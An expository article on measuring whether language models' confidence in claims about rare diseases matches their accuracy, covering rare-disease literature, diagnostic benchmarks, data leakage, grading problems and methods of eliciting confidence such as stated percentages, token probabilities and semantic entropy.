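# Calibrated uncertainty in language models' claims about rare diseases

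## What calibrated uncertainty means for a claim about a rare disease

A language model's uncertainty is calibrated when its confidence in its claims matches how often such claims are right, so about eighty of every hundred claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Language models will answer questions about almost any disease, and they often word wrong answers as firmly as right ones. A reader can check a doubtful answer about a common disease with a textbook or a family doctor, but a rare disease may have no textbook chapter, and the nearest doctor who has treated a patient with it may work in another country.

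### Rare diseases and their literature

In Europe, a disease is rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. Japan's threshold is slightly stricter, while US law sets the limit at 200,000 people in the country, which includes some more common diseases. Lucano (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases*, counted 6,527 rare diseases in Orphanet, the European reference database, as of July 2025. Lucano attributes totals above 10,000 to lists that merge several databases and so count subtypes or genetic causes of one disease as separate diseases. Together, rare diseases affect an estimated 329 to 624 million people worldwide.

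A small number of diseases accounts for most of those people. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the 3,585 diseases for which Orphanet then held usable prevalence data. The 149 most common, about 4% of the total, accounted for roughly four-fifths of all patients. The study classed 84.5% of the diseases as affecting fewer than one person in a million. But the researchers assumed this for most of them, because for 2,840 diseases Orphanet had no prevalence estimate, only published reports of individual patients or families.

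The same data indicate how little there is to read. For 2,496 diseases, the record consisted of reports of single cases, covering 85,680 patients worldwide, or about 34 per disease. Where an intensive literature search finds nothing, Orphanet lists the prevalence as "unknown". Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 2024 data in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* and again found only case or family counts for 79% of the diseases they included.

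Orphanet can list a disease after only two patients have been described, if their clinical picture is distinct. It adds about 120 diseases a year, and 325 of those already listed have had no publications in 25 years. Much of the literature therefore consists of case reports, which describe one patient, and small case series, which describe a handful without a comparison group. A case report can show that a patient improved after taking a drug, but not how often that happens or whether the patient would have improved anyway. Trials could show both, but Malherbe and colleagues point out that the rarity of each condition makes it hard to recruit enough patients.

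### Three reasons for doubt

Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome is a genetic disease that damages small blood vessels. According to Orphanet, it is caused by poor regulation of the alternative complement pathway, a branch of the immune system, and it combines anemia from the destruction of red blood cells, a low platelet count and acute kidney trouble. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot about this disease on behalf of her daughter.

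She might first ask which part of the immune system is at fault. The answer is known, and Orphanet lists it. But the model may name the wrong pathway if its training data contained too little text about the disease. The uncertainty here comes from *a gap in the model's knowledge*, and a database search removes it. The model should look up the answer or, if it can't search, admit the gap and direct her to a source that has the answer.

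Or she might describe anemia and a low platelet count and ask whether her daughter has the syndrome, without mentioning the kidneys. This is *a gap in the patient's details*. Even a model with perfect medical knowledge could not tell whether the daughter has it, so it should ask for the kidney results or list the possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them.

Leaving out such details can make a diagnosis much less accurate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, tested their model RareSeek-R1 on 4,306 patient records. Its first diagnosis was correct in 68% of cases when it received the full text, and in 19% when software had reduced each record to a list of standardized findings. The lists left out information such as family history, scans, the course of the illness and genetic results, though some of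 the drop probably came from mistakes by the extraction software. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), an evaluation of five models on clinical questions, found that they often stayed confident when details were missing, even if the prompt drew attention to the uncertainty.

Finally, suppose that a genetic test finds a variant that no published patient has carried, and the mother asks how likely a second episode is for someone with that variant. This is *a gap in medicine*. Nobody has the figure, so no search or further test will produce it. The model can help by telling her this and describing the nearest evidence, such as what happened to patients with other variants. It should be highly confident that the answer is unknown. Saying firmly that no one knows is better than inventing a risk of 30% and hedging it with "I am not certain".

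A bare "40% sure" could come from any of these gaps, so the mother cannot tell whether to consult a database, ask for a blood test, or accept that no answer is available.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number or phrase that expresses how likely a claim is to be right. The model may state it ("about 70%", "probably"), or a researcher may infer it from the model's behavior. A claim is one checkable statement, such as a diagnosis or a prevalence figure. A paragraph of advice usually contains several claims, which rarely warrant the same confidence.

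Calibration is a property of groups of claims. A single claim made with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 80% was the proper figure. We would expect a calibrated model to get about eight of ten such claims right. Discrimination is the extent to which a model gives right claims higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of how high its confidence is overall. Three imaginary models illustrate how a model can have one property without the other. Each makes 20 claims about rare diseases and gets 10 right.

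| Model | Confidence it gives | Claims that were right | Calibrated? | Tells right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all 20 | 10 of 20 | Yes | Not at all |
| B | 99% on ten, 90% on the other ten | All ten at 99%, none at 90% | No, far too confident | Perfectly |
| C | 90% on ten, 10% on the other ten | Nine of ten at 90%, one of ten at 10% | Yes | Well |

Model A's percentages are accurate on average but don't help a reader judge any particular claim. Model B's percentages separate true claims from false ones perfectly, but anyone who takes them at face value will accept ten false claims rated at 90%. Someone who has the true answers to a sample of B's claims can correct this by relabeling its scale so that 90% means "almost certainly wrong". Relabeling can't help with A, because it gives every claim the same number.

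Real models can resemble B. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested several groups of models on 2,000 patient records, including eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. On ultra-rare diseases (Orphanet's classes below 1 in 100,000), the small models' stated confidence was far too high. Their discrimination, or ability to give right diagnoses higher confidence than wrong ones, ranged from near chance to good. For the best of them, Qwen-32B, a randomly chosen right diagnosis had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A clinician who noticed only that Qwen-32B was usually more confident when it was right could easily conclude that its stated percentages were accurate.

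Good calibration on a mixed set of questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on rare diseases. A model that makes 1,000 claims at 80% confidence and gets 800 right appears perfectly calibrated. But if 900 of the claims concern common diseases and 750 of those are right, then only 50 of the 100 claims about rare diseases are right, far fewer than the stated 80%. Calibration has to be checked on the kind of claim the model will be used for.

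### Abstention and coverage

Abstention means declining to give or endorse an answer because it is too likely to be wrong or because the question has no known answer. In the setting that Jiang and colleagues describe, the system withholds its endorsement of the top diagnosis and passes the case to a human, who still sees the rest of the list of diagnoses. A confident error in that setting leads to needless tests and counseling, but a system that always abstains is useless.

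Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those. If the imaginary models endorse a claim only when their confidence is at least 90%, model A endorses nothing, so its coverage is zero. Model B endorses all 20 claims, half of them false. Model C endorses ten claims, nine of them true, so it has 50% coverage and 90% selective accuracy. Its accuracy would have been 50% if it had answered everything. A cutoff of 95% would have made B flawless, but nobody could know that without first checking its claims against the right answers.

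High selective accuracy means little without the coverage, since a system can reach 100% by answering one easy question. A confidence threshold also doesn't identify why the system is uncertain. If the mother in the earlier example had left out the kidney results, a system that only abstained would have avoided an error but failed to ask for them.

### Why a model can be weak and fluent at once

A language model learns to predict which words are likely to come next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, gives this as the basic reason why confident prose can be wrong, because the model produces a plausible continuation and does not retrieve a verified fact. The model masters grammar and medical phrasing because they recur in millions of documents, but the inheritance pattern of a disease with two published patients may appear in only one document.

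A model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved, in a simplified setting, that a model's rate of fabrication on such facts after the first stage of training is at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even when the training text contains no errors. Many facts about very rare diseases are arbitrary in the same way, though the proof does not deal with medicine. Later training can reduce the errors.

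*PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models perform well on common medical conditions but have severe deficits on rare diseases. Scarcity of text may not fully explain this gap. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, models still did worse on the rarer ones, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out scarcity as the explanation.

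Scarce training text explains the errors better than it explains the firm tone. Kalai and colleagues attribute the tone to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". For example, a model might be able to answer six out of ten questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores six if it leaves those four blank and at least six if it guesses. Because developers choose between models and training methods partly on such scores, models continue to guess.

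In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors, yet it scored slightly lower on accuracy. Both models are now old, but the scoring rule that favored the worse behavior doesn't depend on them, and the great majority of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed still used it.

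### Patients and parents who already use these tools

People with rare diseases and their families already use generative AI to ask about the disease. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, 2026) surveyed 41 adults with a rare disease and 74 parents or guardians of children with one between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these 115 people, 63 had used generative AI tools in connection with the disease. Among those users, 53 had looked for new treatments or clinical trials, 37 had asked for help with test results or clinical notes, 29 had searched for specialists, and 28 had asked for possible diagnoses.

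Thirty-seven respondents said the tools had influenced their medical decisions, ten of them strongly. Ninety had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. Blease gives these figures as 32% and 78%, but both percentages include the 52 people who had never used the tools. If everyone who reported an influence was a user, the share among users is about 59%. Even if all 52 non-users are among the ninety, at least 38 of the 63 users had not discussed the information with a clinician.

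Few respondents accepted the output without question. Seventy-one were at least moderately concerned about accuracy, and several described asking for references or comparing one chatbot with another. Comparing chatbots can miss errors, because two models trained on the same thin literature can make the same mistake. One parent noticed that a tool had given the wrong number of segments in a gene called MED13L and misread the type of mutation in a genetic report. Most parents lack the knowledge to spot either error. Only seven people reported harm, but people could not report harm from errors that nobody noticed.

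The sample is small and far from typical. Two US networks of rare-disease organizations passed the survey link to their members, who chose whether to respond. Three-quarters of respondents had a university degree, 85% lived in the United States, and about a quarter reported the same diagnosis, tuberous sclerosis complex. They are probably more likely than average to try AI tools, and perhaps more likely to double-check the answers. For comparison, Blease cites a more representative US survey from early 2025, in which 38% of people in households with a rare disease had used AI to learn about a condition or its treatment. The newer survey's figure of 55% could be higher because of the sampling, growth in use over the year, or both.

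## Choosing the diseases, the questions and the reference answers

The patients and parents in Blease's survey used AI tools more often to look for treatments or interpret test results than to get a diagnosis. Most tests of language models on rare diseases nevertheless require a diagnosis. *RareLens* (2026), which presents a system for the whole course of rare-disease care, describes existing test sets as mainly checking whether a model can name the disease given complete information about the patient. Calibration on one kind of claim may not carry over to another, so test builders have to choose the kind of claim before collecting any answers.

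### The kind of claim

A diagnostic question lists a patient's findings and asks for the disease, so the model has to choose among thousands of diseases, several of which may fit. A factual question names the disease and asks about its genes, symptoms, prevalence, treatment or prognosis. To answer it, the model has to recall a specific fact that may appear in very few papers.

A model can be more accurate about one kind of fact than another for the same disease. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models on the causal genes and core symptoms of 10,892 Orphanet entries. (This is more than the 6,527 diseases in Lucano's count, presumably because it includes groups or subtypes.) GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 named over 60% of the genes on the reference lists but did worse on symptoms. A calibration test needs to measure the share of the genes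 named by a model that were correct, rather than the share of the correct genes that it named.

Ready-made factual questions cover few diseases. *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (2024) offers 1,360 question-answer pairs on 205 diseases. Treatment and prognosis are harder to test because an open question, such as "How do doctors treat this disease?", produces a paragraph with many claims. A narrower question, such as whether a certain drug prevents relapses, produces one claim that a grader can mark right or wrong, though the reference answer should also record how strong the evidence is.

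A screening question is only about whether the patient has some rare disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on this question in *RareAlert*, using the information available at a first visit. When one patient with a rare disease and one without were picked at random, GPT-5 gave the patient with the disease a higher risk score about 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.905). The AUROC doesn't measure whether GPT-5 could name the disease. About 24% of the patients in the dataset had a rare disease, compared with perhaps 4 to 8% of people worldwide, so a model calibrated on this dataset would probably overstate the risk in an ordinary clinic.

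### Prevalence and volume of literature

Evaluators should test diseases at several levels of rarity and report the results for each level separately. "Rare" can mean that few people have the disease or that few papers describe it. Prevalence indicates how many patients a model's errors could affect, while the volume of literature is a better guide to how much the model has had to learn from. Common diseases usually have more papers, but the correlation is loose, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

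Jiang and colleagues grouped patients by the prevalence of their disease and found that accuracy fell steeply as diseases got rarer. They report that RareArena's creators found no such decline in their own data, a large set of published case reports. In that set, accuracy rose with the number of times the disease was mentioned in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The results probably differ partly because every patient in RareArena comes from a published report, so even its rarest diseases have some literature.

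A separate team, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), also found a link between diagnostic accuracy and the amount of literature on a disease in *RareDxR1*. They grouped 1,025 RareArena patients by how many other RareArena patients had the same disease, a rough measure of how many case reports exist. DeepSeek-R1's first diagnosis was right for 51% of patients whose disease had at least 19 other cases, 41% of those with 1 to 18, and 19% of those with none. Only 52 patients were in the last group.

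It makes sense to record both measures for every disease, for example its Orphanet prevalence class and its number of PubMed articles. Testers can then compare rare diseases that have many papers with equally rare ones that have few. Jiang and colleagues compared only 13 matched pairs, and they had to use the number of patients in their collection as a stand-in for literature. Testers can get enough pairs much more easily if they choose the diseases with this comparison in mind.

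Gaps in Orphanet's prevalence data also affect how diseases are grouped by rarity. Jiang and colleagues used a collection of 780 diseases, of which only 372 had a prevalence class. They put the other 408 in a separate group. Counting these as "less rare" would have lowered the accuracy on less-rare diseases from roughly 40% to 19% and made the drop on ultra-rare diseases look much smaller.

The cutoff for "ultra-rare" also affects a model's measured accuracy. Jiang and colleagues call a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people per million. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review that pooled 15 studies, sets the cutoff at 1 per million. One model, Qwen-32B, was right for 18% of patients whose disease affects 1 to 9 people per million and for 0.4% of those with a rarer disease. Its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases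 would therefore be about 4% with the cutoff at 10 per million and 0.4% with the cutoff at 1 per million.

### Collections of patients

**Phenopacket Store** is a collection of machine-readable records of published patient cases. Each record gives the confirmed diagnosis and lists the patient's findings using terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities such as "absence seizure". Jiang and colleagues used a version with 10,374 patients. Because all the records have the same form, researchers can give a language model and a conventional program identical input, or delete chosen findings and ask again. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* used 4,917 of these records to write patient descriptions in ten languages.

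The collection covers genetic diseases, so it doesn't test how a model handles rare infections or most rare immune diseases. Curators also compiled the findings after the diagnosis was known, and their lists may be more complete and precise than a doctor's notes from a first appointment. To imitate a sparser record, Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. The test was deliberately harsh, since a real doctor would not miss exactly the most telling signs, but it suggests that results from tidy records are optimistic.

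**RareArena** keeps its cases as prose. According to *DxDirector*, RareArena's creators extracted nearly 50,000 rare-disease diagnoses, covering 4,597 diseases, from case summaries in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes RareArena's two tasks. In the screening task (49,760 cases), the text stops before any diagnostic tests such as genome sequencing. In the confirmation task (22,901 cases), it continues until just before the final diagnosis. This division helps in studying confidence because a well-calibrated model should usually be less sure when it hasn't seen the test results.

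Published case reports are also imperfect sources, because doctors tend to write up unusual or instructive patients and the text may give away the answer. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* reports that some patients in PMC-Patients, another collection from the same archive, had already been diagnosed at the point the text describes. Researchers have used language models to remove such clues, but the rewriting can change the clinical meaning.

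**RareBench**, which *RareBench* (2024) introduced, is older and smaller. The version that Yang and colleagues used combines five collections with 1,197 patients in total, and 624 of them come from RAMEDIS, a database of metabolic diseases. A good average on RareBench may therefore mostly reflect skill with 74 metabolic diseases. (Chen and colleagues also call their screening dataset RareBench, but it is a different one.)

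In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary hospital notes. They searched the records of 1,000 patients for mentions of rare diseases, and medical students confirmed them in 145. Searching the text avoids relying on hospital billing codes, which have no direct equivalent for more than half of Orphanet's diseases. Software then extracted an average of 128 findings per patient, most of them presumably unrelated to the rare disease. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first in 20% of cases and in its top ten in 40%.

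These notes are a better test of whether a model can pick out the relevant findings, but a poor test of early diagnosis, because the findings and the diagnosis come from the same discharge summary, written at the end of the stay. The set is also too small to divide by rarity, since its 145 patients have 120 different diseases. Hospital collections can have the opposite fault, with many records but few diseases. Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1 on 4,306 records that cover only 75 diseases.

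### Questions that patients ask

Studies of patient information usually choose one disease, ask several chatbots questions about it and have specialists rate the answers. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* (Yetkin, 2026) did this for MOGAD, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the brain, spinal cord or optic nerves. In May 2025, the researchers asked ten chatbots, with web search switched off, what MOGAD is and how doctors treat it. Seven neurologists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. On a 16-to-80 scale for treatment information, median scores ranged from 23 for Copilot to 50 for Grok 3.

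The question is realistic, and the raters knew the disease well. But the study could not have measured calibration, because each chatbot answered only one question, once, and the raters scored the answer as a whole. The answers included no confidence estimates, and readers cannot tell from a score of 50 which sentences were wrong. To adapt the design, a researcher would have to split each answer into claims, have the neurologists mark every claim, and repeat this for many more questions and diseases.

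Other studies of this kind have similar gaps. In *An Underexplored Frontier*, Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found 12 studies of language models for educating or communicating with rare-disease patients. Most measured accuracy (eight according to the review's results section, ten according to its discussion). Four measured readability, and two measured the quality of communication or the patient's experience. The review mentions calibration only in its list of topics for future research.

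All 12 studies tested a version of ChatGPT, and it answered roughly 70% to 100% of questions accurately. That is far above the diagnostic results, probably because a question like "What is MOGAD?" is much easier than recognizing MOGAD from a list of symptoms. The choice of questions may also have raised the scores. Only three studies based their questions on material from patient organizations or online health sites, so many of the questions reflect what clinicians think patients ask. A test for patients should start from questions patients have asked, including those about prognosis and daily life that nobody can answer well.

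### How accuracy changes with rarity

Jiang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison by rarity. Phenopacket Store contained 4,780 patients with an ultra-rare disease, 1,167 with a less rare one (at least 1 in 100,000) and about 4,400 whose disease had no documented prevalence. The random sample of 2,000 of these patients included 939 with an ultra-rare disease. Each language model received a patient's list of findings and returned up to five ranked diagnoses, with a confidence for each. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of patients for whom the first diagnosis was correct.

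| System | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| **Small general or biomedical models** | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 4.2 |
| BioMistral-7B | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 1.6 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 32.9 | 1.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| **Best of five medical models** | | |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 46.9 | 7.6 |
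| **Large models** | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5 | 22.4 |
| **Conventional programs** | | |
| Phenotype-matching program | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| Exomiser (ranks genes) | 21.2 | 13.3 |

Most of the small models do fairly well on less-rare diseases but get very few answers right on ultra-rare ones. The large models' accuracy also falls by about half or more on ultra-rare diseases, but it is still several times higher than the small models'. Even a perfect confidence score would therefore yield few correct answers from a small model on these diseases.

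The phenotype-matching program, which Jiang and colleagues wrote, contains no language model. It compares the patient's findings with a reference profile of each disease and gives more weight to unusual findings. Its score of 25.6% shows that the lists of findings contained enough information to diagnose at least some of the patients whom the small models got wrong. Its lead over the large models is too small to be reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best figure is slightly too high because, with reasoning on, the model returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the patients without usable answers were harder to diagnose. Among patients for whom it produced an answer both with reasoning on and with it off, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points, half the difference shown in the table.

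The figures for less-rare diseases need more caution, because a few diseases dominate them. The 1,167 patients in the full collection had only 81 diseases, and 405 had neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disease. The five most frequent diseases made up 60% of the group, so a model that recognized only those five could have scored 60%. When the researchers calculated accuracy for each disease and then averaged the results, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. The small models still did worse on ultra-rare diseases, but by a factor of about two to six rather than nine to 25.

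Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. Averaging over patients estimates how often a model will be right in a clinic that sees the same mix of patients, while averaging over diseases estimates how broad the model's knowledge is. Few clinics see the mix in Phenopacket Store, so a new test set should limit the number of patients per disease, and evaluations that use it should report both averages.

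In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use, on 5,213 patients with 378 diseases, also from Phenopacket Store. OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the language models, ranking the right disease first for 23.6% of patients and in the top ten for 36.8%. Exomiser, using the same findings and no genetic data, ranked it first for 35.5% and in the top ten for 58.5%.

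Exomiser did much better here than in the table, at least partly because the scoring was different. Reese and colleagues asked it for diseases and accepted a general name in place of the exact genetic subtype, whereas Jiang and colleagues required it to rank the right gene first among about 20,000. o1-preview's 23.6% was also scored more leniently than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.4%, and it covers diseases of every prevalence rather than only ultra-rare ones, so the two figures do not show that progress has stalled.

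DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, is the newest model in these comparisons, and stronger models may do better. Older models already score higher on full case reports. *RareDxR1* measured 42% for GPT-4o, 44% for DeepSeek-R1 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,025 case reports from RareArena. Full case reports are probably easier than lists of findings, either because they contain more detail or because the models were trained on them.

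Accuracy can depend more on the test set than on the model. In the studies that Nguyen and colleagues pooled, average accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, a larger gap than any they found between types of system. DeepRare, which *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes as a model with access to over 40 specialized tools, scored between 29% and 73% depending on the test set. Rarity explains only part of this variation. MAC Medline, a test set with only one patient for each of its 301 diseases, has nearly the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, yet the best unaided models scored 16% to 20% on MAC Medline and 32% to 46% on RareBench.

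### Cases that the system has already seen

A language model's training data may include the case reports that researchers use to test it. Nguyen and colleagues judged all 19 results in their analysis to be at high risk of bias, and for 18 of them one concern was that test cases could have leaked into the training data. Leakage is a particular problem for measuring calibration, because a model that has memorized a case can be both right and justifiably confident about it, which is little evidence of how it will behave with a new patient.

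Test results can be misleading in a similar way when a model was trained on the diseases being tested, even if the patients are new. MINT, a model trained for this task, was right for 47.6% of outside patients whose disease was in its training data and 7.0% of those whose disease was not. Test sets should therefore include diseases the developers did not train on, and patients whose reports appeared after the model's training data ends. Unpublished hospital records are another option, but privacy rules make them hard to share.

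Conventional programs can benefit from leakage too. The phenotype-matching program uses disease profiles drawn from published papers. For 61% of the test patients with ultra-rare diseases, the paper that described the patient was also a source for the profile of their disease. Jiang and colleagues corrected for this by removing every finding that only the patient's own paper supported, which lowered the program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 49.4% to the 25.6% in the table.

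Even that may be too high, because one curator created nearly 99% of the patient records and also wrote many of the disease profiles. A stricter correction, which removed every finding mentioned in the patient's paper, gave 5.2%. That correction probably removes too much, since it also deletes findings that other papers had established independently. The researchers also ran the program on 243 patients with ultra-rare diseases from three unrelated collections and got 23.0%, but the results ranged from zero to 54% across the collections. The program is clearly more accurate than the weaker small models, but its true accuracy remains uncertain. The same overlap between patient records and disease profiles may have helped Exomiser in the comparison by Reese and colleagues.

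### Reference answers that are wrong or disputed

Reference answers can go out of date. In 2023, international experts published diagnostic criteria for MOGAD that made the disease easier to distinguish from multiple sclerosis and related diseases. A test that took its answers from an older review could mark a model wrong for following the new criteria. Each reference answer should therefore list its source and the date somebody last checked it. If an answer has changed recently, the tester can use the question to check whether the model's knowledge is current.

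Experts also disagree about whether an answer is right. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 80 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which two scorers gave the same score only 66% of the time. Agreement depends largely on what the graders have to judge. The neurologists in the MOGAD study agreed closely on the overall quality of each answer, perhaps because they had a detailed rating form. It takes specialist knowledge and a rule about near misses to decide that "heart failure secondary to severe pre-eclampsia" is not close enough to a pregnancy-related heart attack to count as correct.

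Grading errors can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, and graders mark one in ten of its answers incorrectly, at random. The model will then appear to be right only 86% of the time, and so overconfident by nine percentage points. At least two people should grade each answer independently, and researchers should also report the results without the answers on which the graders disagreed.

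When there are thousands of answers, researchers use software to compare each one with the reference diagnosis. This is difficult because a disease can have several names. Riley-Day syndrome, for example, is also called hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy type III. Reese and colleagues matched answers to entries in Mondo, a catalog that links the names and codes of different disease databases, and found a match for about 95% of them. The *RareDxR1* study compiled a list of synonyms, while Jiang and colleagues used a language-processing model to find the closest name. If the software misses a synonym, it counts a correct answer as a confident error, so someone should check a sample by hand, preferably with extra cases from the rarest diseases.

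The tester also has to decide how exact a diagnosis must be. Reese and colleagues accepted "geleophysic dysplasia" for "geleophysic dysplasia 2", which is fair when the model has no genetic data to tell the subtypes apart. For a family planning another child, the subtype may be the most important part of the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that in seven of 15 near misses by their phenotype-matching program, the program's diagnosis and the correct one were inherited differently, one being dominant and the other recessive. A doctor who trusted the program in those cases would have ordered the right genetic test but told the parents the wrong risk for their next child.

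## Obtaining a confidence value from the model

To test calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence value for every claim, but language models don't normally attach one to their answers. The evaluator can ask the model for a value, take it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or infer it from how much the model's answers vary. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and can give very different values for the same diagnosis.

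### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is right. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the reply. If the answer is a list of possible diagnoses, the prompt should request a percentage for each one, as Jiang and colleagues did, because a single figure could refer to any claim in the reply.

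The prompt should also define the scale. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate "the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain". That wording is confusing, and it doesn't specify that answers rated 80 should be right eight times out of ten.

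Boie and colleagues had the model answer first, then sent the question and answer back and asked for a rating. In a setup like this, the rating can depend on who seems to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers to exam questions, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence ratings averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was also larger. An evaluator can avoid this inflation by pasting the answer into a new user message. But if this lowers every rating by the same amount, it doesn't make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

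### Hedging words

Models also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", which the evaluator has to convert into numbers to score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered the models seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, so that "somewhat high" became 0.67. The model or a reader may use that phrase for a different probability. Confidence expressed in words also changed more with the apparent author of the answer than confidence expressed in percentages, with an average difference of 27 points.

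Hedges in ordinary prose are harder to score because the evaluator must decide which claim each one covers. In "This is probably atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome, a disorder of the complement system", "probably" applies to the diagnosis but not to the description of the disease. If a chatbot ends every answer with the same hedge, such as advice to see a doctor, the hedge can't help a reader separate good answers from bad ones.

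### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence value.

Calculating confidence from token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the model's provider has to release the probabilities, and many don't. For this reason, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues had to leave the Claude and Gemini models out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025). Jiang and colleagues could not get usable probabilities for DeepSeek's models either.

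Using the probability of the model's answer as its confidence works better for multiple-choice letters than for disease names. Suppose a model always recognizes Riley-Day syndrome but uses that name half the time and "familial dysautonomia", another name for the same disease, the other half. Each name then has a probability of about 50%, which understates the model's confidence in the diagnosis. Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in a name can overstate confidence, because once the model has written "Riley-", it is almost certain to write "Day" next, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

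One way around this, called P(True), is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) had an average calibration error of about 0.29 across the six chat models, compared with 0.61 when the models stated their confidence as a percentage and 0.50 when they stated it in words. All three figures are high partly because the models had to rate every option of each four-option question. A model that gave 100% to every option would have had an error of 0.75.

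Training a model to follow instructions and chat also makes its token probabilities less reliable. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the original and chat versions of six models, the calibration error of the answer-letter probabilities was about 16 percentage points higher in the chat versions. Most of the increase came from the training and a small part from the chat format.

### Agreement among repeated samples

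An evaluator can also ask the same question several times with the model's randomness switched on and measure how often the answers agree. This needs only ordinary access to the model, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

The answers may agree in substance while using different words. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how widely they are spread. Suppose an evaluator asks ten times about a baby who cries without tears, feels little pain and has unstable blood pressure, and gets these answers:

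| Answer | Times given | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Riley-Day syndrome | 4 | A |
| Familial dysautonomia | 2 | A |
| Hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy type III | 1 | A |
| Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis | 2 | B |
| Allgrove syndrome | 1 | C |

The first three names refer to one disease, so disease A has 70% of the answers, B has 20% and C has 10%. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the diseases, where *p* is each disease's share:

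0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.16 bits

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same disease, and 3.32 bits if each meant a different one. Counting each of the five names as a separate disease would give 2.12 bits and make the model look much less certain than it was.

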